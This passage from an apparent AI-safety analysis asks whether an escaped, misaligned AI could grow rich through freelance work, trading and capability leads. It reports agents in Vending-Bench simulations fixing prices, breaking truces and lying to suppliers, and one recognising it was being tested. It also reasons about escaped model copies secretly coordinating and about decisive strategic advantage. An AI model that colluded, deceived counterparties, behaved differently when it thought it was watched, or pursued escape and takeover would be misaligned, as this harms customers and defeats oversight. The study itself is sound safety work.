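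Checking the work is expensive too, because AI isn't yet reliable at it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.3 percent. So people would have rejected at least 65 percent of the work the judge approved. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A client would have had to open the model to notice. Until automated checking improves, someone has to pay a person to do it, which keeps prices well above the cost of computing.

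### When the market fills up

AI has greatly increased the supply of music, but its share of listening is much smaller than its share of uploads. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Many of those streams may also have been fake, since Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

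Deezer labels such tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience. Even without that policy, 90,000 new tracks a day would compete for a limited number of listening hours. The platform also controls much of the access to listeners. An agent could therefore produce a thousand songs very cheaply and still earn almost nothing from them.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws in software, had a similar flood of submissions. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had offered rewards since 2019 and paid roughly $100,000 for more than eighty real flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15 percent of reports used to be correct, but fewer than 5 percent were in 2025. Many of the others were plausible AI-generated reports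 of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg had estimated in mid-2025 that these made up about a fifth of all reports, so people were also sending many bad reports without obvious help from AI.

People can profit from flooding a project with weak reports. A report with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10 to its sender, who may need only a dollar's worth of computing to write it. If the developers spend an hour on each report, they spend a hundred hours for every real flaw. In 2025, curl began asking people to disclose their use of AI and banning those who sent in worthless reports. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying rewards altogether. An agent that could find real flaws lost that income too, because sorting the good reports from the bad took the developers too much time.

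### What an AI without a legal identity could use

Growing demand helps a misaligned AI least. If cheaper manuals lead companies to order 18 times as many, agents have more work, but new agents can freely enter the market, so competition still pushes the price down to the cost of producing a manual. The extra orders raise profits only while there are too few agents to fill them.

Identity checks can keep freelance prices up by limiting the number of sellers, but they also exclude any AI that can't pass them. Large freelance platforms may ask for government identification, and withdrawing money usually requires a bank account or payment service with its own checks. A person could hold the account for the AI, but that person could demand much of the income because verified accounts would be hard for the AI to get. A false identity might also work, but the AI would risk losing the account and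 any money in it.

The new agent marketplaces are easier to enter. Chiu and colleagues describe these marketplaces as having limited verification and undeveloped reputation systems, so a skilled newcomer has trouble standing out there too. Easy entry also lets in AIs similar to the misaligned one, which makes high prices unlikely.

Lasting client relationships are more promising. A client who has received good work from a pseudonymous agent for a year may not want to risk switching. The agent could use copies of itself to serve many such clients at once. But it can't sign an enforceable contract or sue a client who refuses to pay, and it would lose its reviews if the platform closed its account. It would also have to start with small jobs to build a record, and entry-level projects are disappearing faster than the rest of the market.

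A misaligned AI that is more capable than its peers would do best with difficult work. It could make up for its lack of credentials by asking for payment only after the client accepts the result, although it would have to cover the computing costs of every failure. This offer works well when the client can check the result easily, for example by running a program against a set of tests. But other agents can make the same offer, so the AI can charge well above cost only for jobs that they can't finish.

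## Do AI agents in the same market compete or collude?

Freelance prices fall because each agent gains by undercutting the others. If all the agents kept their prices high, each could keep earning an excess return, and step 4 of the competition argument would fail. They might agree to do this by messaging each other, or each might learn from experience that price cuts start price wars. AI agents have done both in simulations, although their agreements often broke down.

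### One agent with a vending machine

Much of the evidence on recent models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the company's first simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well a model can acquire capital, "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". At the time, every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule.

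Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices, answers refund requests and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, $15,515.

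These agents had a location with customers from the first day, whereas agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* have to think of real businesses and find real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three newer models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to judge a new business, but the simulated balances are a poor guide to what an agent could earn on its own in the real economy. The simulations are more useful for studying how agents treat one another.

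### Several machines at the same location

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

The table compares what models earned alone with what they earned in two Arena rounds. The third competitor in July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished with about $3,200. The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

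| Round | Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Some news reports confused results from competition with results from models running alone. For example, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's earnings in competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure as the model's average when running alone.

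All five models earned less when they had rivals, as one would expect if competition lowers profits. But the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of competition. The September averages come from six solo runs and four Arena games, and results vary a lot between runs. Opus 5's solo average has a margin of plus or minus $2,094, half the size of its drop. An agent in the Arena also has to deal with its rivals' emails, offers and lies, which could cost it money even if nobody cut a price. Its balance also depends on which rivals it meets.

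The totals are also odd, because the three September models together made $26,554, 84 percent more than GPT-6 Sol made alone. Three sellers sharing one machine's customers could not earn more in total than a lone seller already making the most of those customers. So either the location had more customers than one machine could serve, or the solo agents were missing a lot of profit. A cleaner test would keep the customers fixed, run one to five copies of the same model, and repeat every game with email switched off.

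Even the lowest September balance was about sixteen times the starting balance, so competition among the three sellers had not eliminated their profits. But no other sellers can enter the Arena, and the location fee stays at $2 a day whatever the machines earn. Grok 4.7 could have paid about $20 a day more for its location and still broken even, not counting the cost of its computing. In a market with free entry, other agents would have offered the landlord nearly that much extra.

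### Proposals, truces and refusals

Agents in the Arena have tried to fix prices since at least early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, according to Futurism. Some models have tried this much more often than others.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished last.

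Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also did 24 runs of its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even after adjusting for this, its rate of emails about coordination was more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

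Opus 5 went further in July, when it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It was also the least reliable partner, breaking eleven truces, according to TechRepublic, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Neither breaking truces nor refusing refunds won it the round. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds in six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead.

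In September, none of the three models colluded. Andon Labs found from Opus 5.5's reasoning and messages that it had considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. All three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. A lie like this lowers one agent's costs without raising its rivals' profits, so unlike a price agreement, it could put that agent ahead, at least until rivals told the same lie or suppliers stopped believing it.

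The change between July and September shows that we can infer little about AI agents in general from a single round. Developers can apparently alter a model's willingness to collude within months, in either direction. A high price doesn't prove an agreement, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists overpricing among the mistakes that cost the model money, and the model lost its Arena round to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

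Some agents also realise that they are in a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the solo version after recalling from the benchmark's paper that every product has a set price sensitivity, reference price and base level of sales. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent may collude more readily than it would in a real market if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less readily if it thinks its developer is watching.

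### Why an agent would keep its price up

In the earlier example, two agents translate contracts at a cost of $4 each. If clients will buy 1,000 translations a month at any price up to $10, and both agents charge $10, each agent makes $3,000 a month. If one agent charges $9.99 instead, it takes every client and makes $5,990, so undercutting is clearly better over a single month.

Undercutting stops being the better choice if the rival retaliates. Suppose the rival charges $4 from the next month on. The undercutter then earns nothing instead of the $3,000 a month it used to make, so one month of punishment cancels the gain. As long as each agent expects the other to react this way, both do best by charging $10, and they can do so without a contract or any communication.

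More sellers make this harder. With ten agents, each earns only $600 a month at the high price, while an undercutter can still take almost the whole $6,000. It gains about $5,400 in the first month and loses $600 in every month of punishment, so the price war has to last nine months to deter it. With *N* sellers, the punishment has to last at least *N* − 1 times as long as the undercutter went unnoticed, and slightly longer once interest is included. The other sellers also earn nothing during the price war, so they may be tempted to end it early.

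Software agents can collude more easily when they react quickly to one another's prices. If they check prices every hour, an agent that undercuts the others gets only one hour of extra sales before a price war starts. With ten sellers, a nine-hour price war is enough to cancel that gain. But this works only if the agents can see the prices. On a freelance platform where bids are private, an agent that loses a job may not know whether a rival broke their understanding by bidding lower or had better reviews.

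### Collusion without messages

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020) were the first to show clearly that simple learning programs can discover this kind of retaliation on their own. They had two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program received only the previous round's prices and its own profits, and learned by trial and error which price worked best after each combination of prices. The programs could not send each other messages.

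The two programs' profits typically reached about 85 on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 100 is a monopolist's profit. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. In most cases the cut lowered the first program's overall profit, so the programs were keeping prices high by punishing cuts, not just failing to learn. The score fell to 64 with three programs and 56 with four.

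The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, and a shop that changed its prices daily would need centuries. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns there may not carry over to the real market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) took programs that had learned to collude with one partner and matched them with programs that had trained separately. Collusion broke down and prices returned to competitive levels. Each program had apparently learned the responses of one particular rival.

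Language models don't need such long training, because the text they were trained on already describes price wars. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market similar to Calvano's, with instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, and their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions moved prices considerably, so an owner could cause or prevent collusion unintentionally.

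There is also some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them seemed to have adopted the software. Stations without a nearby competitor gained nothing, so it is unlikely that margins rose simply because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay. The researchers had to infer from stations' price changes which ones used the software.

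The most relevant study for a misaligned AI that trades is by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who put learning programs into a market like Kyle's. The programs traded more cautiously than theory predicts for equally informed rivals, and earned more. When there was little noise trading, the programs could tell from the price whether one of them had traded too heavily, and they learned to punish it. When there was a lot of noise trading, they traded cautiously because of a bias in how they learned. After a large order lost money by bad luck, a program would stop placing large orders and never find out that they were usually profitable. All the programs had this bias, so they all traded less and shared a larger profit.

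The second kind of restraint would be easy to exploit. A more capable trader that kept testing larger orders would find that they were profitable, and it would earn more because the others were cautious. The first kind is harder to exploit because the others would respond to the larger orders.

### What breaks a price agreement

The experiments mostly use two or three sellers and allow no new ones to enter. The markets in the competition argument have many sellers and free entry, and free entry is harder for a cartel to deal with than a large number of sellers.

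Suppose the translation agents never undercut one another and the price stays at $10. Together they make $6,000 a month. If taking part costs each agent $100 a month, new agents will keep joining as long as an equal share of the $6,000 is worth more than that. Entry stops at 60 agents, when each agent's share just covers its costs and none earns an excess return, even though the cartel has kept the price at $10. Step 4 therefore holds even when agents collude successfully, provided that newcomers can enter. Collusion could undermine it only in markets where something else already limits entry, such as a licence, a scarce location or a reputation that takes years to build.

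Newcomers may also refuse to collude. If one agent can serve the whole market and charges $5, nobody else can charge $10. A market with more models is more likely to contain such an agent. If each of ten sellers independently has a 90 percent chance of joining a cartel, all ten will join only 35 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both refused to join cartels, and any seller can deploy a model like them.

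Agents in larger simulated and real markets have mostly competed. In the job marketplace that Chiu and colleagues simulated, revealing the previous round's winning prices made agents undercut one another, even though it would also have made undercutting easy to punish. On Ethereum, 19 large searchers bid against one another repeatedly for 19 months and still paid more than 60 percent of their revenue to builders. The leading searchers' ties to builders make that figure harder to interpret, but the group doesn't seem to have learned to keep its bids low.

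### Who gains from a cartel

A cartel raises the returns of all its members, so it does little to put one member ahead of the others. If collusion lifts every member's growth from 5 to 20 percent a year, a misaligned AI's share of the group's wealth stays the same. But its share of the whole economy grows, at the expense of customers and of sellers in other markets. Step 5 therefore holds only within the cartel.

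If a cartel divides sales equally, its small members can grow faster, relative to their wealth, than large ones. In the ten-agent example, $600 a month is 6 percent of the wealth of an agent with $10,000 and 0.06 percent for an agent with $1 million. This could help a poor misaligned AI in its first years, but it matters less as the AI gets richer because the $600 stays the same.

Agents that stay out of a colluding group may do better than its members. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds (1983) showed this for Cournot's model. Ten separate sellers each earn 3.3 percent of a monopolist's profit. If eight of them act as one, the market behaves as if it had three sellers, each earning 25 percent. The eight used to earn 26 percent between them, so they end up slightly worse off, while each of the two outsiders earns more than seven times as much as before. If a ninth seller joined,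 the group would gain from colluding, earning 44 percent instead of the 30 percent its members earned separately.

An agent could also use cooperation to control a rival. In the June tests, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Such an arrangement puts the supplier ahead only if the buyer has nobody else to buy from.

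### Copies of the same model

The usual analysis of cartels assumes that each member wants the money for itself, but copies of one misaligned model might not. If they share an aim that doesn't depend on which copy pursues it, they have no reason to undercut one another or break a truce, and no need to divide the proceeds. They therefore don't count as separate competitors. A market with a thousand agents may have only three or four independent competitors if most of the agents run on a few popular models.

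In the earlier insider example, a hundred competing traders made $990 between them. If all hundred are copies that act as one, they can make $5,000, as much as the lone insider did. One independent trader with the same information would cut the copies' combined profit to $2,357, or to almost nothing over many rounds of trading. A few independent agents therefore protect a market better than many copies do.

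Other copies of a widely used model are an escaped copy's closest competitors if they serve their owners faithfully, but they can leave the best opportunities to it if they secretly share its aims. Kokotajlo's worry about the copy that stays behind at the company therefore applies to every copy working in the market. Copies that hold back so that one account grows faster would also put a single agent ahead, which an ordinary cartel can't do.

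The copies would have to do this while working for owners who want returns. A fund whose trading agent regularly passed up good trades would do worse than funds using other models, and its managers might switch. The copies would also need to recognise one another, or at least make compatible choices without communicating. Identical models given similar information might make compatible choices because they reason alike.

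The evidence is mixed on whether models can recognise their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance, and that models better at this also rated their own summaries more highly. Tim Davidson and colleagues (2024) had models write questions to identify their own answers, and found no general ability to do so. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. An agent might not need this skill to find copies of itself, because agents often state which model they run on, though a rival could lie about this.

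Models that recognise their own copies don't necessarily favour them, either. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) had language models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling a model that it was playing against itself made it contribute more or less, depending on its other instructions. These were ordinary models with no hidden aim to protect, so the results are weak evidence of how copies with such an aim would behave.

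## How long can a more capable agent keep its lead?

To charge well above cost, an agent has to do something its rivals can't. The critics' first reply to the competition argument is that a misaligned AI might do this just by being more capable than the other agents in its markets. Its wealth would then depend on how much it earned from the advantage and how soon rivals caught up.

### When a small advantage wins the whole prize

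A translator who works 10 percent faster than others can earn about 10 percent more, but a trader's profit from a price gap depends on arriving before other traders. One who reaches the gap 10 percent sooner may earn all of the profit, because the gap has closed by the time anyone else arrives.

Luck reduces the faster agent's advantage. Suppose two agents race for price gaps worth $100 each, and one is a millisecond faster on average. If the difference between their times has a standard deviation of one millisecond, the faster agent wins 84 percent of the races and earns about five times as much as its rival. If the standard deviation is ten milliseconds, the faster agent wins only 54 percent.

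A slight advantage earns an agent much more in a race than in an auction. The winner of a race would keep the whole profit, while the winner of an auction like Ethereum's can keep only the amount by which its trade's profit exceeds its closest rival's.

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares at high speed between 2010 and 2014. Firms outside the five fastest had average trading revenue of about 10,900 kronor a day from these shares. Being in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600, so the leader earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Once the researchers took rank into account, a firm's absolute speed made no clear difference.

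The fastest firms earned more in total because they captured more trades; their earnings per krona traded weren't reliably higher. Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began offering faster connections. The results of the three firms that rose in the speed ranking improved relative to those of the four that fell. That suggests speed caused the higher earnings, although seven firms is a very small sample.

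The leader had to keep improving to stay in front. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five nearly caught up. A firm that had kept its winning 2010 speed would have lost most races in 2014. But newcomers tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner, and the market remained just as concentrated.

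Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, so they could see who lost each race. Firms raced to trade a typical large company's shares 537 times a day. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

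Three firms accounted for about 55 percent of the wins and 66 percent of the losses. They dominated the races but did not win them reliably, probably because they were close enough in speed to beat one another. An average race was worth only about £2, but races to trade shares in the hundred largest companies were worth roughly £27 million a year in total on this exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

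A language model takes far longer than ten microseconds to produce a word, so a misaligned AI would have to design a fast trading program and run it on machines next to the exchange's. The AI would first need money and a contract with the exchange or a broker.

### Bargaining with a better model

A more capable agent may also get better prices when it negotiates. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each had a $100 budget and let AI agents buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without asking the employees for approval.

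The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the versions differed or which one would count until they had completed a survey. Anthropic then revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus versions. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

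In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Comparing sales of the same items across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, or about 13 and 12 percent of the $20.05 average price. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

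People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they got worse prices. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but a sample this small could also miss a real preference. The evidence that people didn't notice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices.

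The participants were volunteers who all worked for Anthropic, and most of the items were cheap. The agents had little reason to deceive one another, though they might in a commercial market. The price estimates include only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may exaggerate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The experiment also compared Anthropic's best model with its smallest, so it doesn't show how much a small lead over a close rival would be worth.

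Even so, a difference of 12 or 13 percent could matter a lot to an agent that resold goods. Suppose a Haiku agent could only break even, buying and selling at $20.05. With Anthropic's estimated advantages, an Opus agent would buy for $17.60 and sell for $22.73, a gain of 29 percent on each resale. It could keep doing this only while it found people with weaker agents to trade with. Anyone can pay to use Opus, so those people could remove its advantage by switching, but they would first have to realise they were getting bad deals.

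### How far ahead the best models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long it takes before anyone can download a model as capable as an earlier leading one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. On December 3, it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

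The general gap was similar in the preceding year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, an ability that a misaligned AI could use to earn or steal money. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached its six-to-seven-month figure by comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

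These figures depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide to unfamiliar work. However, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi above three leading closed models and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

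An agent also competes with other closed models, and the leading ones are close in capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A customer who could use both had little reason to pay much more for either. An agent built on one of them would have led open-weight models by several months but, on this index, would have had no lead over an agent built on the other.

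Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. All of these comparisons start when a closed model becomes available outside the laboratory. If the laboratory finished the model two months earlier, its lead over open-weight models was two months longer than the published gap.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a misaligned AI is six months ahead of its peers, and this lead lets its wealth grow by 20 percent a month while theirs grows by 5 percent. Both rates are very high, since even 5 percent a month is about 80 percent a year. In six months, the AI turns $10,000 into about $29,900, while a peer that started with the same amount has $13,400. The AI is then only about 2.2 times as rich as that peer. A rival that started 10,000 times richer than the AI and also grew by 5 percent a month would still be about 4,500 times richer.

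The table shows how many times larger the AI's wealth becomes relative to its peers' at other growth rates and with other leads. The peers' wealth still grows 5 percent a month.

| AI's growth per month | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 72 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 48 | 2,281 |
| 200% | 23 | 544 | about 296,000 |

An agent that starts small and grows 20 percent a month would still be small after even a year's lead. By the catch-up formula given earlier, an agent with $10,000 would need about seven years at that rate to overtake a fund that starts with $1 billion. It would need about 18 months if it doubled its money every month, or 11 months if it tripled it.

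Real trading firms have earned high returns on their capital, but not nearly that high. Baron and colleagues found in the public filings of five high-frequency trading firms that a year's trading revenue ranged from about 60 to 237 percent of capital. Even the top figure, before costs, equals only about 11 percent a month if the firm could reinvest everything.

An agent that doubled its money every month would have to make about $1.3 billion in the eighteenth month. That is more than 13 times the combined yearly profit of the leading searchers on Ethereum and the arbitrageurs on Polymarket.

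These calculations assume that the AI's growth slows to its peers' rate when they catch up. It might do better if it had used its lead to gain a lasting advantage, such as a reputation or a long contract for cheap processors. It could also do worse, because an escaped copy's trained parameters don't improve unless it can train itself further, and rivals may soon be using better models. If the rivals' wealth then grew by 8 percent a month and the AI's by 5 percent, they would cancel its 2.2-fold gain in about 28 months. The AI could use newer models to run its business, but so could its rivals.

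### Released and unreleased models

An escaped copy of a released model is no more capable than the other copies, no matter how far the model is ahead of other models. The escaped copy might still behave differently, because it might be willing to do things that the other copies refuse to do.

An unreleased model's only equals may be the other copies inside the laboratory that trained it, and those copies are probably writing code or running experiments. A copy that escaped would have few or no equals in outside markets until the laboratory released the model or someone else built one as good.

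Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long such a lead might last. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later. A copy of Mythos Preview that escaped in April might therefore have had about five months before its victims and competitors could download something comparable. It might have had longer if it had escaped before the announcement, or less time if another company had released a comparable closed model first.

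Keeping a dangerous model private prevents criminals from using it, and in this case it gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But it also keeps ordinary businesses from using equally capable agents, so an escaped copy would face less competition. A laboratory that knew about the escape could increase competition by giving trusted companies access to the same model, as long as their copies didn't secretly share the escaped copy's aims.

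### Could a modest lead be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered much larger leads in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage that would let an AI project or an AI "achieve complete world domination". Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy or catch up. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

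Past technological races give some idea of how long leads typically last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. Neither leader used its head start to take over the world. Bostrom warned that an AI might be more willing to use such an advantage, partly because it might lack the internal disagreements and aversion to risk that restrain governments.

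In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano doubts that one project will get far ahead, because slightly weaker AIs would already be in use and the leader would face strong competitors. People who expect a sudden jump often point out that humans are far better at technology than chimpanzees, despite having fairly similar brains. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss a simple, enormously valuable improvement for long.

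In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepts for the sake of argument that progress may be gradual, but argues that a modest lead could still be enough. A fixed lead in months becomes a larger lead in technology as progress speeds up. A project that is six months ahead is 19 percent better if some ability doubles every two years, but eight times as good if it doubles every two months. Christiano's gradual curve eventually becomes very steep, so a few months could matter more near the end than a few years did at the beginning.

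Faster progress increases the leader's advantage only if rivals stay the same number of months behind. It might also help them catch up, since they can use AI to reproduce the leader's discoveries. Raschka's figures show no consistent trend in how far open-weight models trail the leaders. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Open-weight developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders as both improved. If progress has sped up, a two-month gap now represents more progress than it did in 2024.

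A lead could matter much more if AI speeds up its own development. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors imagine a leading American company whose AIs eventually improve its algorithms about fifty times faster than human researchers could. At that pace, two months' work produces as much progress as people would make in about eight years. A rival two months behind could then face a far more capable opponent, although its own AIs would presumably be speeding up its research too.

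Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought estimated more moderate effects in 2025. They gave about a 60 percent chance that AI able to do all the research needed to improve AI software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Even at three years of progress per year, a four-month lead would be worth about a year of progress at the earlier rate.

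Computing power could limit this acceleration, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies' spending to try to estimate how easily extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In one version of their model, extra labour could do so fairly easily, which would allow rapid self-improvement. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, it could hardly do so at all. They couldn't tell from their data which version was right.

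An escaped copy with $10,000 would be badly placed to benefit from faster AI research, even if computing power were only a moderate constraint. The laboratory it left would have far more processors, many more copies of the same model and all the results of earlier experiments. A misaligned AI that stayed inside could use those resources while working on its successor, as one does in *AI 2027*. Competition for trading profits or freelance jobs would barely slow that AI, because the company already pays for its computing.

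## Can an agent protect its edge by keeping it secret?

An agent no more capable than its peers can still earn an excess return if it knows something they don't. In the earlier model of informed traders, a single equally informed rival could remove nearly all of an insider's profit over many rounds of trading. Secrecy is therefore valuable mainly while the agent is the only one with the information.

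An agent can lose its secret if its trades reveal the information, if others watch and copy its method, or if others find the same thing independently.

### What trades give away

A secret method can stay valuable much longer than a secret fact, which loses its value once the agent's own trades have moved the price. An agent that has found a better way to estimate harvests from satellite pictures can use it every year, and rivals who see the price move don't learn how the agent made its estimate.

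Methods only slightly better than chance are especially hard to work out from trades. Charles-Henry Monchau of the Swiss bank Syz quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time. An observer who saw every trade and its result would need about 18,000 of them to distinguish that success rate from coin-tossing with reasonable confidence. Even then, the observer would know that the method worked but not how.

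### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the strongest evidence that secrecy can protect an edge. The firm's founder, Jim Simons, refused to explain how the fund made its money, and according to Fortune (2024), competitors tried for decades to imitate it. PWL Capital (2020) says employees are legally bound to secrecy.

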